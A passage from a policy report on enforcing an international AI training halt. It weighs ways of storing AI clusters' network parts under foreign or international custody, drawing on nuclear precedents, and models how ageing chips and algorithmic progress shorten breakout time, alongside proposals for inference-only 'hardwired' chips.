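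A government that kept its network parts in its own country could drive them back to the data centre in a day or two. In the middle estimate for the example cluster of 65,536 accelerators, that would cut reassembly time from 63 days to 45.

### Observers who can only count

In *A New Nuclear Triad*, Turner (1998), a former director of the CIA, proposed a plan called "strategic escrow". The United States and Russia would each move warheads to storage sites some distance from their launchers and invite the other to station observers there. The observers could count what went in and out, but could not stop the owner from taking its warheads back.

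If a country removed warheads from storage, the observers would raise the alarm, which would give diplomats a chance to settle the dispute. The country would also need time to make the weapons ready again. Turner expected this to take three or four days, but Blair expected weeks or months for warheads in depots, so Turner's figure may apply only to a small number of weapons.

In *The Dilemma of Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*, Turner (2001) proposed that the United States start alone by moving 1,000 warheads at least 300 miles (about 480 kilometres). If Russia did the same, each side might have only about 1,000 warheads left outside escrow after four or five years. Later, the two countries could move components of the stored warheads to even more remote sites. Turner saw "utterly no risk" to the United States, because it could retrieve its warheads whenever it wanted. For the same reason,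 he thought a president could order the move without a treaty. Neither country set up such a system.

Distance would account for little of Turner's delay. A convoy averaging 40 kilometres an hour would cover 480 kilometres in 12 hours, and refitting the warheads would take up most of the three or four days. The same journey would add half a day to reassembling a training cluster.

Observers who can only count would still be more useful for AI hardware than for warheads. If the observers saw the crates leave, other governments would have about 145 days before the example cluster finished a run of 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with 45 days for reassembly and 100 for training. But the observers would not notice if the government left the crates in place and installed other parts instead.

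### Two keys

Under joint custody, the store would have two locks, and the owner's government and another party would each hold one key. The nearest precedent is NATO's arrangement in Europe, where an ally's aircraft cannot carry American bombs until American custodians release them.

A second lock would stop an official acting alone, but a government could cut through the door. In NATO's arrangement, the American guards are a stronger barrier than the lock. American guards at a store in China, or Chinese guards at one in the United States, would provide the same protection, but neither government seems likely to allow this.

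Each country could instead store its parts on the other's territory, but the host could then install its rival's switches and transceivers in its own clusters, many of which could use them. A jointly guarded building in a neutral country would avoid this problem. The two countries would each hold a key and could share the cost, and whichever side's staff lost or damaged parts could pay for them. However, either country could refuse to turn its key even when the other had a right to retrieve its parts.

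### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns a reserve of reactor fuel in a country where it has no territory or police of its own. The reserve consists of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, and is meant for countries whose normal supplies fail. The host agreement, which the two sides signed in 2015, forms part of a Kazakh law, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016). Several of its terms would suit a store of AI parts:

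- **Seizure:** Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate the agency's property, and its courts may not interfere with it.
- **Entry:** Nobody may approach the uranium without the consent of the IAEA's director general, except for safety inspections, the plant operator's agreed work and emergencies. The operator must report each of these visits.
- **Protection:** Kazakhstan provides the guards. The IAEA may add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment.
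- **Cost:** The IAEA pays for the uranium, equipment and transport, plus one euro a year for storage. Kazakhstan pays for electricity, heating and its own staff.
- **Loss:** Each side is liable for what its own people do, and each must insure against claims by others. A separate convention covers nuclear accidents.
- **Shipments:** The IAEA gives Kazakhstan 90 days' notice before bringing property in or taking it out.
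- **Duration:** The agreement runs for ten years at a time, and either side can decline to renew it with a year's notice. After a serious breach, the other side can end it in a year, and the side at fault pays to move the uranium if it has to leave the country.

The IAEA's director general decides whether to release uranium from the bank, using criteria that the board approved in advance. A country qualifies only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it can't obtain fuel elsewhere. It must also have a full inspection agreement, a finding that it has not diverted nuclear material, and no inspection dispute before the board. The country pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only as fuel for power reactors.

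Under these rules, no single government can demand the uranium or veto its release. But the IAEA bought the uranium with donated money, so no previous owner wants it back. The bank shows how a host and an international body can divide the work of running a store, but not that a powerful state would hand over its own equipment or that Kazakhstan's guards could hold off such a state.

### Choosing a host country

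A third country could also hold the parts on its own authority, without an international body. Russia keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for other countries this way. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, pays for the reserve and the IAEA inspects it, according to Rosatom's *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved*. But a host that seems acceptable when it signs an agreement may later become a party to a conflict. Several years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Rosatom listed Ukraine among the members of the fuel centre that offers these supplies.

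A country with little AI industry would be a better host for network parts than one with large clusters, because it would have less use for them and would gain no lead in AI by delaying their return. However, a small state might give way to economic or military pressure from a large one. Dividing each country's parts between two hosts would reduce what a large state could gain by pressuring one of them, but it would cost more and require two sets of inspectors.

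Which country holds the sealed parts matters more than how far away they are. The example cluster's parts would fill about six shipping containers, which cargo aircraft could bring back from another continent in a day or two. But if the host country is outside the dispute, an owner who tried this without permission would have to get that country's cooperation or attack it.

Storing parts abroad can also delay an owner who has a right to retrieve them. Bailey and Barish similarly objected to storing targeting data far from American missiles because they thought an enemy might prevent its return. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA needed a separate agreement to move uranium through Russia. A store of AI parts should therefore be near a port or an airport that neither rival controls.

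The table compares the four arrangements, assuming the owner uses the stored parts instead of buying others. The entries for two keys and a third country are partly suggestions, because the precedents don't settle every point.

| | Owner's country, foreign seal | Two keys | International body's store | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | North Korea; Turner's plan, with observers | American bombs in Europe | Uranium bank | Russian fuel reserve |
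| Who can reopen it | The owner's government | Both key holders together | The body's head, under agreed criteria | The host government |
| What stops seizure | Fear of the response | Foreign guards | The host's guards and legal promises | The border and the host's guards |
| When warning starts | When someone breaks the seal or observers see crates leave | When the owner asks for the second key or breaks in | At the formal request, before any notice period | At the request, if the host reports it |
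| Who pays | The owner's government | Both key holders | Members or donors, with help from the host | The host or the parties |
| Who bears a loss | The owner's side | The side at fault | The side at fault, with insurance | The host, if it failed to guard the parts |

### Countries that own clusters but make no parts

An ally of the United States or China that has large clusters but makes no switches or transceivers would have to buy replacements if it lost access to its stored parts. In the 2026 market, they might take more than a year to arrive. If its suppliers refused to sell to it, it might be unable to rebuild a cluster at all.

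Such an ally might prefer to leave its parts with its larger partner, as NATO countries leave the bombs with American units. But if the United States held the parts, China would have good reason to count the ally's clusters as American, because Washington could decide when they resumed training. An international store would avoid this problem and give the ally some protection against its partner.

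The ally would also want a say in the rules. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an executive council governs the halt, with the United States and China as its first members. They would require only a small number of governments to agree to rule changes, and they expect to add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". An ally that makes no parts might not qualify. It could ask instead for a guarantee that it would get its parts back on the same day as the United States and China.

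### Compensating private owners

Governments own the warheads in Turner's plan, but private companies own most large AI clusters. At the prices used earlier, buying the example cluster's switches and transceivers would cost up to $687 million. Buying them for all the world's frontier accelerators, which equal about 308 such clusters, would cost up to $212 billion. By comparison, NucNet reports that donors gave $150 million for the uranium bank, enough to cover its estimated costs for 20 years.

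Renting the parts would be cheaper at first than buying them. If they lose their value evenly over five years, a fair rent would be about $137 million a year for the example cluster, or $42 billion for all 308. A company could keep legal title, which would make the parts easier to return. The ban on seizure in Kazakhstan also appears to cover assets the IAEA manages but does not own, so an international body might be able to protect the parts without buying them.

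The companies' largest loss would come from the halt itself, since accelerators that can only run existing models may earn less than ones that can also train new models. Governments should handle compensation for that loss separately from claims for lost or damaged parts, because the companies would suffer it even if inspectors enforced the halt without removing anything. The simplest rule would be for each government to compensate its own companies, so that American taxpayers would not be paying Huawei. The custodian would pay only for parts it lost or damaged. Poorer member countries with foreign-owned data centres might need help from a common fund.

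### Should anyone be able to block a release?

North Korea's case is the best argument for a veto. Its letter reached the IAEA 77 days before US officials confirmed that the reactor was running again, and the inspectors reported the broken seals about ten days after the letter, but neither warning prevented the restart. If the fuel rods had been in another country, North Korea could not have taken them by cutting seals. A veto would also reassure a country that doubts it could respond in time, because that country would not have to rely on sanctions or an attack.

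But a great power is unlikely to let a rival decide when it may use its own equipment. Turner recommended escrow to Americans because the Russian observers would have no control. No great power gave up control of its own property in any of the precedents here. NATO allies accept an American veto over American bombs, and Kazakhstan promised not to touch uranium it never owned.

For a country that makes its own parts, a veto would also add only 18 days of delay in the middle estimate. That is the time a government saves by retrieving its stored parts instead of finding replacements. If replacements took eight weeks to arrive instead of four, a veto would add 46 days. Better controls on spares and new production would make a veto more valuable, but until they exist, the United States and China would be giving up a great deal of control for a few weeks' delay.

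A fixed waiting period would be easier to accept. Any party could demand its parts back, and the custodian would have to release them after, say, 90 days, the same length as the IAEA's notice to Kazakhstan. The other parties could not refuse, but they would have that time to negotiate or prepare a response. The parts would have to be stored outside the owner's territory, because otherwise a government in a hurry could take them before the wait ended. It could still buy replacements, which might take only two to eight weeks, but that would break the agreement.

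### Rules for returning the parts

The store's rules should state who may declare the halt over. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift restrictions once researchers have spent years solving problems in AI alignment (the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. A warehouse manager can't judge whether the world has met these conditions, so the custodian should wait for a formal decision by the council and then return every party's parts on the same timetable.

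Cheating by another party is a harder case. North Korea justified ending the freeze by citing the oil deliveries that the consortium had suspended over the alleged enrichment programme. The store would not restrain anyone if each party could reclaim its parts simply by accusing another, but honest parties might never recover theirs if the accused had to agree to the release.

A neutral panel could decide whether to release the parts, but it would have to exist before the dispute began. Kazakhstan and the IAEA would refer a dispute to three arbitrators, and each stage of choosing them can take six months before the president of the International Court of Justice steps in. In the fast estimate, a government could refit the example cluster and complete its largest run in 110 days. A standing panel with a deadline of perhaps seven days would suit an AI halt better. The rules could list the evidence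 that would justify a release, such as inspectors finding reconnected racks or a government refusing inspectors a second visit.

The rules also have to cover withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave only one day's notice. It argued that it had already given the rest in 1993, when it announced its withdrawal and then suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. An agreement on AI parts should require any party that suspends its withdrawal to give full notice again if it later decides to leave.

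Returning everyone's parts as soon as the panel confirms a violation would deter cheating, but it could turn one country's violation into a general race. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against that of ending the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. To give them more time to decide, the custodian could first deliver the crates to the honest parties' data centres with the seals intact. Inspectors would open them only if the violator failed to stop by a set date. The honest parties would then have their parts on site, while the violator would still have a reason to stop.

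## How does the ageing of stored accelerators change the threat?

An accelerator loses value as newer ones overtake it, but it can also become more dangerous, because better algorithms let the same chip train a more capable model. In the example below, one country's share of the world's computing power falls from 10% to about 1% over three years of a halt, while the most its chips could achieve in a training run of fixed length rises more than sevenfold.

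During the halt, most accelerators would keep running permitted work and age through use, while the switches and transceivers would age in crates. Accelerators would sit idle only in halls with no permitted work.

### How fast new chips overtake old ones

Epoch AI's hardware data give these approximate long-run trends. The memory figure comes from its 2023 study and is the most dated.

| Measure | Gain per year | Gain after three years |
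|---|---|---|
| Speed of a leading accelerator in 16-bit arithmetic | 43% | 2.9 times |
| Operations per unit of energy | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Operations per dollar | 30% | 2.2 times |
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | 19% | 1.7 times |

Memory has recently grown faster than that. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 gigabytes, and its GB300, from 2025, has 288, or 3.6 times as much.

A government with three-year-old accelerators would therefore need almost three times as many to match a new cluster, but it could still use them. Macrocosmos trained its 100-billion-parameter model on A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, argues that what matters is total computing power, meaning the quality of the chips multiplied by their number. A larger number of chips can make up for lower quality, up to a point.

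Large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years. That period reflects competition as well as wear, because an old accelerator uses more electricity than a new one for the same work. A government breaking a halt would care much less about the electricity bill, and its data hall would already have enough power.

### Wear, spares and shelf life

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how often accelerators fail in use. In 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about half of them because of faults in the accelerators or their memory. If each of those faults had permanently disabled a different accelerator, the loss rate would have been about 9% a year. The real rate is probably much lower, because a restart clears many faults. The example below assumes 3% a year.

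Public data on accelerators in storage are scarce. A packaged chip can last well over a decade in a dry room, but the parts around it are more vulnerable. Coolant can corrode pipes, seals dry out, batteries run down and flash memory slowly loses its contents. Owners can limit the damage by draining the cooling circuits and testing the machines from time to time. A custodian would also have to maintain the network parts. The example cluster of 65,536 accelerators has 393,216 transceivers, and if 1% of them failed each year, about 11,700 would have failed after three years.

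Once a maker stops producing an accelerator model, owners may have to strip some racks for parts to repair others. Owners also eventually lose software support. Nvidia ended support for its Volta chips in new versions of its main programming software in 2025, about eight years after the chips launched, but older versions of the software still run on them.

Ageing could make the stored network parts more valuable to their owner. In three years, most new transceivers may be too fast for the network cards in today's servers, and the switch trays inside an integrated rack generally work only with accelerators of their own generation. Many new switches can run their ports at lower speeds, which reduces the problem. But an owner who needed exact replacements might find them only in the sealed store or in other old data centres.

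### Better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a model needs to reach the same score. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) studied image recognition between 2012 and 2019. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) studied text models and gave an estimate with wide uncertainty. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed at the rate of progress in a 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

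| Estimate | Time for the computing needed to halve | Gain per year | Gain after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14 months | 1.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| Amodei | 6 months | 4 times | 64 times |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times |

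The slowest and fastest estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of about 30 after three years, so nobody can say in advance how dangerous stored accelerators will become. The gain may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the past improvement to methods that help large runs more than small ones. If this is right, an owner limited to single racks would benefit less than one who reconnected the whole cluster.

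A halt would probably slow this progress, because researchers test new methods by training models. MIRI's draft agreement would also restrict the research itself. But people could still experiment on small models, and existing chatbots could help them.

Even slower progress could make up for a large shortage of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. If the computing needed for that model halved every year, 16,000 chips would be enough after just over three and a half years.

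### One stock over a three-year halt

Suppose a country owns 10% of the world's 20.2 million frontier accelerators, and call their combined computing power 100 units. Each year 3% of them break and nobody replaces them. Algorithms become twice as efficient each year, which is less than the central estimate by Ho and colleagues. The stock's effective computing power is then:

effective computing = working computing × 2<sup>years</sup>

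If chip production continues, we assume that the world's total computing power doubles each year and that the new chips go to other countries. If production stops, everyone's accelerators break at the same rate.

| Years into the halt | Working computing | World share, production continues | World share, production stops | Effective computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| 1 | 97 | 4.9% | 10% | 194 |
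| 2 | 94 | 2.4% | 10% | 376 |
| 3 | 91 | 1.1% | 10% | 730 |

The last column is the same in both cases. A country whose share has fallen to 1.1% can still train a model that would have needed 7.3 times its original stock. That multiple would be 3.1 with an algorithmic gain of 1.5 times a year, and 25 with a gain of three times a year. Breakage matters little by comparison, since any algorithmic gain above about 3.1% a year outweighs it.

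A smaller share makes the country weaker in some ways. Its rivals could run more copies of existing models, for example to find and repair security flaws, and they could overtake it if the halt collapsed. But their extra chips would not stop the country from finishing a dangerous model in secret.

Under the same assumptions, inspectors have less time as the halt goes on. The table starts from the example cluster's run of 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and shows how long an equally capable model would take later in the halt. Reassembly still takes 63 days, and the last column subtracts the same 86 days for hidden work and other governments' response.

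| Years into the halt | Training run | Breakout time | Longest safe inspection interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 days | 163 days | 77 days |
| 1 | 52 days | 115 days | 29 days |
| 2 | 27 days | 90 days | 4 days |
| 3 | 14 days | 77 days | None is short enough |

Monthly visits would become too rare after about a year. Repeating an old frontier run would not by itself be a great danger, because models of that quality would already be in use. But the same shrinkage applies to any more capable model that the halt was meant to prevent. If the owner trained for the full 100 days in the third year, the resulting model would match one trained with about 4.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations using the original algorithms.

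*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, identifies the same interaction for unmonitored chips. Better algorithms do more harm when there are more of these chips to run them on.

### Limiting new chips

Continued production would give every country more chips to cheat with. In the example, the world's effective computing power would grow 64-fold in three years if production continued and slightly more than sevenfold if it stopped. Stopping may still look worse, because it would keep the country's share at 10% instead of letting it fall.

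*Agreements Have a Clock* bases its time limit on this growth. In its model, even halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible only until month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes it impossible from the start. The exact month depends on the paper's assumptions, but a five-year pause like the one the AI Futures Project has proposed would be harder to sustain if factories kept running at full output.

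MIRI's draft takes a middle course by letting the coalition cap yearly chip production. If the cap were a fifth of the world's initial stock, and all the new chips again went to others, the country's share of world computing power would fall from 10% to about 6% in three years. The total would grow by half instead of eightfold. The cap would not stop algorithmic progress on existing chips.

Such a cap is enforceable because there are few producers. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory whose output inspectors can't track and, in the worst case, halting production of all new chips. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. *The Closing Window* also says new chips are much easier to track than those already sold.

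Growth in computing power also matters when a halt ends as planned. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 account of a debate about pausing AI, describes the worry about a "compute overhang", in which hardware keeps improving during a pause and developers make one large jump afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this catch-up. In its model, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated risk during the pause but removes 0.201 afterwards. A pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the total. The result assumes that risk rises in proportion to the speed of development, and the paper notes that a steeper rise could make the catch-up more dangerous. A production cap would leave less unused hardware for such a jump.

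### The hardwired pause

In an October 2026 working paper with more than 20 co-authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a more lasting way to deal with old accelerators. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian and Holliday describe a pause of about ten years involving both the United States and China.

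Members would phase out the old accelerators once enough inference-only chips were available. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen say in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that this would keep the old chips from fuelling a renewed race. The plan would also allow internationally governed research sites where scientists could use training-capable chips openly.

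One kind of inference-only chip already exists. *Hardwired*, an article about the Toronto company Taalas, describes a chip with all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built permanently into its circuits. Taalas claims the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, but *Hardwired* reported no independent tests. At the same density, a model with 671 billion parameters would need about 84 such chips. Companies have had little reason to buy hardware tied to one model because better models keep appearing, but a pause would remove that drawback.

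Other inference chips may be less secure. Scher and Thiergart rate the idea as moderately feasible within one to four years, but warn that owners could probably adapt some current inference chips for training with little effort. A chip that accepted new weights could also generate text for reinforcement learning. Built-in weights would make this much harder, although the Taalas chip can load small add-on sets of weights.

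The plan depends on finding the old accelerators. Krueger (2026), a co-author of the paper, estimates in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. Fithian argues for a high figure because such expensive equipment leaves records of manufacture, sale and tax deductions. Governments could certainly find more than the 15% that Epoch AI has located from public sources. But smugglers avoid such records, and Transformer reports that a White House official believes the Chinese model Kimi was almost certainly trained on Nvidia chips that developers had smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand.

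Even 0.1% of the world's stock is about 20,000 accelerators. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in four to six months on more than 100,000 accelerators. At the same speed per accelerator, 20,000 would need at least 20 to 30 months. If algorithms became twice as efficient each year, the same 20,000 would need only two and a half to four months after three years. After ten years at that rate, about 100 accelerators could repeat the run in the original time, though extending today's trends that far is little more than a guess. Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen accept that more efficient training would make cheating easier to hide, and say that the length of the pause depends partly on this.

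### What each approach leaves behind

If an agreement based on storage collapses, owners still have every working accelerator and need only a network to connect them. After a completed hardwired pause, a government would have to use hidden accelerators or make new ones. The factories would still be running and could return to an old design. An advanced chip usually takes three months or more to produce, so a country with its own factories might need most of a year to make the chips and build a cluster.

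A country without such factories would wait far longer. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It advocacy campaign, estimates that copying the supply chain for the most advanced chips would probably take more than a decade. China falls between the two because it makes weaker chips at home. Transformer puts Huawei's expected output for 2026 at 750,000 chips, so 65,536 chips would be about a month's production.

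| | Storage, production continues | Storage, production stops | Hardwired pause after the phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old accelerators left | All that still work | All that still work | Only hidden ones |
| New chips | Many, able to train | None | Inference-only |
| Factories | Running | Idle | Running, with other products |
| Delay before training in the example cluster | 10 to 175 days | The same, or longer if spares run out | Most of a year with factories; possibly a decade without |

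The hardwired pause therefore provides a much longer delay, but not at the start. Inference-only chips may take years to design and produce in quantity, and services would suffer if the old accelerators were removed first. Fithian acknowledges that governments would have to control the existing chips in the meantime. Storing the network parts takes only weeks and could provide some of that control.

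The online essay *systematically dismantle the ai compute* argues against keeping the old hardware at all. Its reasons are that governments will find it harder and harder to rule out that someone is using the remaining chips to build a dangerous system, and that they will be tempted to build one themselves. The three-year example supports the first reason.

### Skills and factories decay too

Nuclear history suggests that stored hardware is not enough to restore a capability. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on interviews with weapons designers to argue that part of the designers' skill exists only as judgment, which newcomers learn by working beside experienced people. If everyone stopped designing weapons for a generation, successors would have to reinvent some of that skill.

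The United States had trouble remaking a material code-named Fogbank when it refurbished its W76 warheads. It had stopped making the material, and the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process survived and almost all the experts had left. Engineers rebuilt the plant, but their first product did not work properly. Los Alamos later explained that the process needed an impurity that modern cleaning methods had removed, and that the original workers had not known it was needed. The problem delayed the warheads by about a year.

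An AI halt would erode skills more slowly. Staff would still run the data halls every day, and saved software and logs record much of what training engineers do. The people who know how to keep tens of thousands of accelerators working on one model might take other jobs, but a government could retain some of them by letting them train small models. Inspectors can't measure how much skill a team has lost, so other countries should not count on that loss for extra warning.

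Skills can also grow during an agreement and make the stored equipment less important. The essay *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause* takes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent for an AI pause. As part of that deal, Iran stored about 13,000 centrifuges under IAEA monitoring but continued limited research on better ones. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran installed more advanced machines and enriched more uranium, and its estimated breakout time fell from about a year to a few weeks.
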